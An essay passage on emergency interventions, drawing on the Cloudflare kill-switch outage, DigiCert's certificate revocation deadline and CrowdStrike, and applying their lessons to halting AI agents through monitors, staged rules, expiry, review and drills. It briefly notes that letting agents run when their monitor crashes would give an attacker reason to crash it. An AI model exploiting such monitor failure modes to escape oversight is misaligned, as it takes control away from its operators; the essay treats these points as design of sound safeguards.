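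Cloudflare (2025) describes how this went wrong. Engineers were gradually introducing the larger limit when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. The tool had no effect on customers, so they turned it off with a kill switch meant for disabling misbehaving rules. The kill switch sent the change to the entire network within seconds.

Cloudflare had used the kill switch many times, but never on this type of rule, which runs a further set of rules. The software skipped the rule as instructed and then looked for its results. There were none, so the software failed and returned an error message instead of the website. The bug had been there for years. It affected only customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software who used a particular set of rules, but they accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

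| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers apply the kill switch |
| 08:48 | The change reaches the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers begin to reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All websites work again |

Detection took three minutes and the reversal took one. Finding the cause and deciding what to do took the other 21. If the system had automatically undone the latest change as soon as the alerts arrived, the outage would have lasted about four minutes. Automatic reversal can be dangerous when the latest change blocks an attack, but this one had only turned off a testing tool.

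The engineers had followed the standard procedure for the kill switch. After a similar, longer outage on 18 November, Cloudflare had begun work on releasing this kind of change gradually, but it hadn't finished. An emergency control can therefore cause a serious failure even when people use it correctly. The same could happen if a company used an untested command to disable one tool for all of its AI agents.

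### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

DigiCert is a certificate authority, a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. Before issuing a certificate, it verifies that the customer controls the website's address. In one method, the customer adds a random code to the address's public records, in some cases with an underscore in front. In July 2024, DigiCert discovered that it had sometimes left out the underscore since August 2019.

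The underscore prevents the code from matching the name of a real address. DigiCert (2024) calls the odds of an accidental match "practically negligible", since the code has at least 150 random bits, or more than 10^45 possible values. But the underscore also protects websites that let users choose their own subdomain names, because one of those users could otherwise pass the check for the whole site. DigiCert reported no misuse.

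The industry's rules didn't allow certificate authorities to weigh the risk. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of these authorities and browser makers, sets the rules. Under the current version (CA/Browser Forum, 2026), as in 2024, an authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that it can't rely on the check of the address. A revoked certificate can make browsers warn visitors away, so the customer has to install a new one before the revocation.

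Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's public incident report, gives the following timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Mon 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the flaw |
| Mon 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert has a list of affected certificates and gives customers 24 hours |
| Tue 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer has gone to court |
| Tue 30 July, 18:50 | The court forbids the revocation of that customer's certificates |
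| Tue 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert postpones the deadline for everyone, to 3 August at the latest |
| Thu 1 August | DigiCert gives up trying to sort urgent requests for delay from ordinary ones |
| Sat 3 August, 20:47 | DigiCert has revoked all 83,267 certificates |

Revocation took almost five days from when DigiCert had the list and almost six from its first report. DigiCert counted the 24-hour limit only from when it had the list. More than 20 hours had passed by then, partly because the team with access to the data was absent. The limit therefore has the same weakness as the legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents.

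Alegeus, the customer that went to court, provides websites for healthcare accounts. It asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a judge can issue in urgent cases, sometimes without hearing the other side. Under the legal test set out in CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), the applicant has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that it will probably win the case, that it would lose more without the order than the other side would with it, and that the order is in the public interest. Alegeus argued that millions of people could lose access to their accounts because of DigiCert's mistake, and that a week's delay would hurt nobody. The court granted the order about 20 hours after DigiCert's notice.

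The court also decided in a hurry and on incomplete evidence. Alegeus had not submitted all the contract documents, and the industry's rules require customers to accept that an authority may revoke certificates immediately in such cases. With fuller evidence, the court might have ruled the other way.

The order covered one customer, yet every affected certificate missed the deadline. DigiCert (2024) explains that some operators of critical infrastructure couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting services. But the company had refused all delays until the last few hours, so it hadn't recorded which customers needed one. Once it allowed exceptions, so many customers claimed exceptional circumstances that staff couldn't review the claims before the extended deadline. Many customers had missed the notice, and some took it for a phishing email. Most still replaced certificates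 by hand.

### Was the deadline too strict?

The incident divided security specialists. Watson Ladd started a public discussion, *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* (2024), in which he doubted that widespread revocation within 24 hours was realistic. Matt Palmer replied that authorities should become able to do it. He compared the certificates to a driving licence, which a reckless driver can lose without having caused an accident, and argued that anyone who wants to keep a faulty certificate should have to prove it safe. Another participant wanted authorities to revoke certificates as soon as they had a list, because outages would push customers to automate replacement.

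Palmer's argument is convincing when a thief may have a certificate's secret key. It is weaker here, because the probable harm from waiting five days was tiny, while revoking at once could have cut people off from their healthcare accounts. The better argument for strictness is that if authorities postpone every difficult deadline, customers have no reason to prepare, and the next case may involve stolen keys. Google's Chrome team accepted that customers faced real difficulties this time, but had already said it was concerned that late revocation was becoming routine.

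The deadlines are also oddly ordered. An authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if the address check was unreliable, but may take up to five days if it has evidence of actual misuse. The 24-hour limit gave less protection than it seemed to, because revocation doesn't always take effect at once. Where an authority offers online status checks, each answer can remain valid for up to ten days, so software that saved an answer just before the revocation might keep accepting the certificate long after the deadline.

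### Which safeguards delay the response

The table compares eight safeguards against the three cases.

| Safeguard | Use in these cases | Effect on the first response |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Would have spared most CrowdStrike and Cloudflare customers | Slows it, unless staff release the measure before they need it |
| Reversible step first | Worked for Cloudflare, but DigiCert had none available | No delay |
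| Safe state | CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's software could have ignored the fault and kept running | None, or the time needed to finish a task |
| Automatic expiry | Would have made DigiCert's revocations less urgent | No delay |
| Prompt review | DigiCert lacked the information to do it | No delay if it comes after the halt |
| Compensation | Would have shared the losses without preventing them | No direct delay, but it can make people hesitate |
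| Restart rules | Cloudflare had a working version to return to, whereas CrowdStrike's customers needed repairs | No delay |
| Drills | Could have exposed the weakness in all three cases | Speeds it up |

### Staged release

If CrowdStrike had sent its instructions to 1% of the computers first, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The first stage must last longer than it takes to notice a fault. Cloudflare's alerts arrived within three minutes, so even an urgent change could go out to everyone in four five-minute stages. Taking 20 minutes does almost no harm when the change only turns off a testing tool, but it may be worse than risking a faulty change when attackers are already at work.

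A company can avoid this delay for AI agents by gradually introducing a halt rule long before it is needed, then letting it act immediately. It can first run the rule without letting it stop anything and count how often it would have halted a harmless agent. Confirming a low rate takes a long time. To be 95% confident that false halts are at least five million actions apart on average, the company must observe about 15 million actions without one, which takes 17 days at ten actions a second. Trials also miss effects that appear only at full scale, such as the rush to sell before China's market-wide breaker closed trading.

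CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its rapid instructions in more stages, and it lets customers choose when and where to receive them. Customers who delay them may be exposed to new attacks for longer, but a hospital and a software company can reasonably make different choices.

### Reversible steps and safe states

A step is reversible only if its effects can be undone along with the command. CrowdStrike could withdraw its instructions in moments, but that couldn't restart the computers that had already crashed. An engineer can restore a suspended agent's access in a second, but that won't recover a customer order that expired during the suspension. A company should therefore test how long its agents take to return to normal work after a halt, and use that time to estimate what a false halt costs.

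The certificate rules do not allow an authority to suspend a certificate, and once it revokes one, it must keep that certificate on the revocation list until it expires. This keeps the system simple for browsers, but it means that a mistaken revocation cannot be undone. A monitor that can suspend an AI agent's credential can act on much weaker evidence, because it can restore the credential later.

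A second, independent check can make a halt unnecessary. A member of Google's Chrome team suggested that authorities verify each address in several ways from the start. If one method later turned out to be flawed, the certificate could stay in use because the others would still support it. A company could likewise require two separate approvals for an agent to use a database, so that a fault in one wouldn't force the company to cut off the agent.

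CrowdStrike and Cloudflare are changing how their software fails. CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading a value that isn't there. Cloudflare is replacing code that drops requests when a settings file is faulty. The new code will record the error and either return to the last working settings or let traffic through unexamined. Letting traffic through keeps websites running but leaves them less protected, so some services will probably let customers choose. A news site might want to stay online, while a bank might prefer to block traffic until the filter works again.

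A company has to decide what its AI agents should do if the monitor that watches them crashes. Stopping every agent could interrupt essential work, but letting them all continue would give an attacker a reason to crash the monitor. One compromise is to let agents keep reading and drafting but not change, send or pay for anything until the monitor is working again.

### Expiry

Permissions that expire make some interventions unnecessary. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) approved shorter certificate lifetimes, in steps from March 2026 to March 2029. The maximum falls from 398 days to 47, according to the ballot notice *Voting Period Begins*. If certificate ages are evenly spread, a faulty certificate would then have 23.5 days left on average instead of 199. For a flaw as minor as the missing underscore, letting the certificates expire might be enough. Authorities don't have to revoke the shortest-lived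 certificates. Frequent renewal also forces customers to automate it, which would remove the main reason they couldn't meet DigiCert's deadline.

A halt can also expire automatically, so that an agent doesn't stay suspended because a reviewer forgot about the case. But a harmful agent could then start again, and in the earlier example the monitor would need another 31 actions to stop it, at a cost of $31,000. Ending a false halt early saves at most $100,000, so automatic expiry is worthwhile only if more than about a quarter of halts are false. With the threshold in the example, only about 2% are, so the agent should stay suspended until someone has looked at it. Expiry suits halts that a monitor imposes on weak evidence, because most of those halts will be false.

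### Review and restart

Review after a halt doesn't slow the first response, but it has to be prepared in advance. DigiCert tried to decide which customers deserved more time while those customers were rushing to replace their certificates and had an incentive to claim an emergency. It would have been easier to agree beforehand which systems were critical and what proof their operators had to provide. An AI company could keep a list of hospitals and emergency services, with a contact for each. During the Fable suspension, Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users.

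The company also needs enough reviewers for the number of people a halt affects. An appeals desk that handles ten cases a day is of little use if a faulty rule halts ten thousand agents. The company then needs to lift all the halts from that rule at once, which it can do only if it has recorded the reason for each. Thailand's banks faced a comparable surge of complaints in 2025, when account freezes spread to innocent traders.

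A restart rule should name the person who decides and the evidence they need. If a monitor halted an agent, the engineer might have to identify the actions that raised the total and either explain them or fix their cause. If thousands of agents stopped together, the company should restart a few first, because the fault may still be there. A gradual restart makes a false halt last longer for some users, but it doesn't delay the halt itself.

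### Compensation

Someone who halts another company's agent usually doesn't pay for the interruption. If they leave that cost out, the value they use for C in the threshold formula is too low, and they will halt too readily. Requiring them to compensate the victims of false halts corrects this. But if they must pay for every honest mistake, while the harm they prevent would have fallen on other people, they may wait too long. A common fund could cover the direct costs of reasonable mistakes, while those who halt agents carelessly or make false statements would remain fully liable.

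Courts already make regulators pay in some cases of the second kind. Ballard Spahr (2024), a law firm, describes a case in which the SEC persuaded a judge to freeze the assets of a company known as DEBT Box and appoint a receiver before the company could respond. After it emerged that the SEC had made several material misstatements, the court ordered it to pay parties in the case. Compensation can't replace a quick review, because money paid months later doesn't bring back lost customers, but it does give officials a reason to check their claims before they ask for an emergency measure.

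### Drills

Rehearsing interventions makes them faster and more accurate. Testing Cloudflare's kill switch on each type of rule could have revealed the bug without an outage. CrowdStrike now tests every field with specific values, which would have exposed the missing 21st value. A company could rehearse with AI agents by halting a few on a quiet day, checking that the stop takes effect everywhere, and timing how long the agents take to resume.

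Certificate authorities have made such exercises compulsory. In July 2025, 29 authorities and three browser or software companies voted for CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025), with no votes against. It requires each authority to plan for revoking many certificates at once, test the plan every year and improve it afterwards. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* lists what the plan should contain, including what triggers it, who does what, which steps are automatic, how to reach customers, and a time target for each phase. An independent assessor has to review the plan. Mozilla's sample plan takes effect if a problem involves at least 100 certificates or 1% of those in use, so staff don't have to debate whether the situation is serious enough.

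A plan doesn't guarantee a timely response. The Chinese authority SHECA, one of the 29 that voted for the ballot, reported a late revocation in autumn 2025. It counted 6,920 affected certificates, of which 1,391 were still valid, and said it was following its mass revocation plan. Annual tests are useful only if they measure whether the authority can meet the deadline with real customers, who may not read their email.

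Organisations that depend on AI systems also need to practise working without them. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and that organisations need a plan for it. If a hospital has rehearsed a day without its AI system, a mistaken halt does less harm. Whoever decides whether to halt the system can then act on less evidence.
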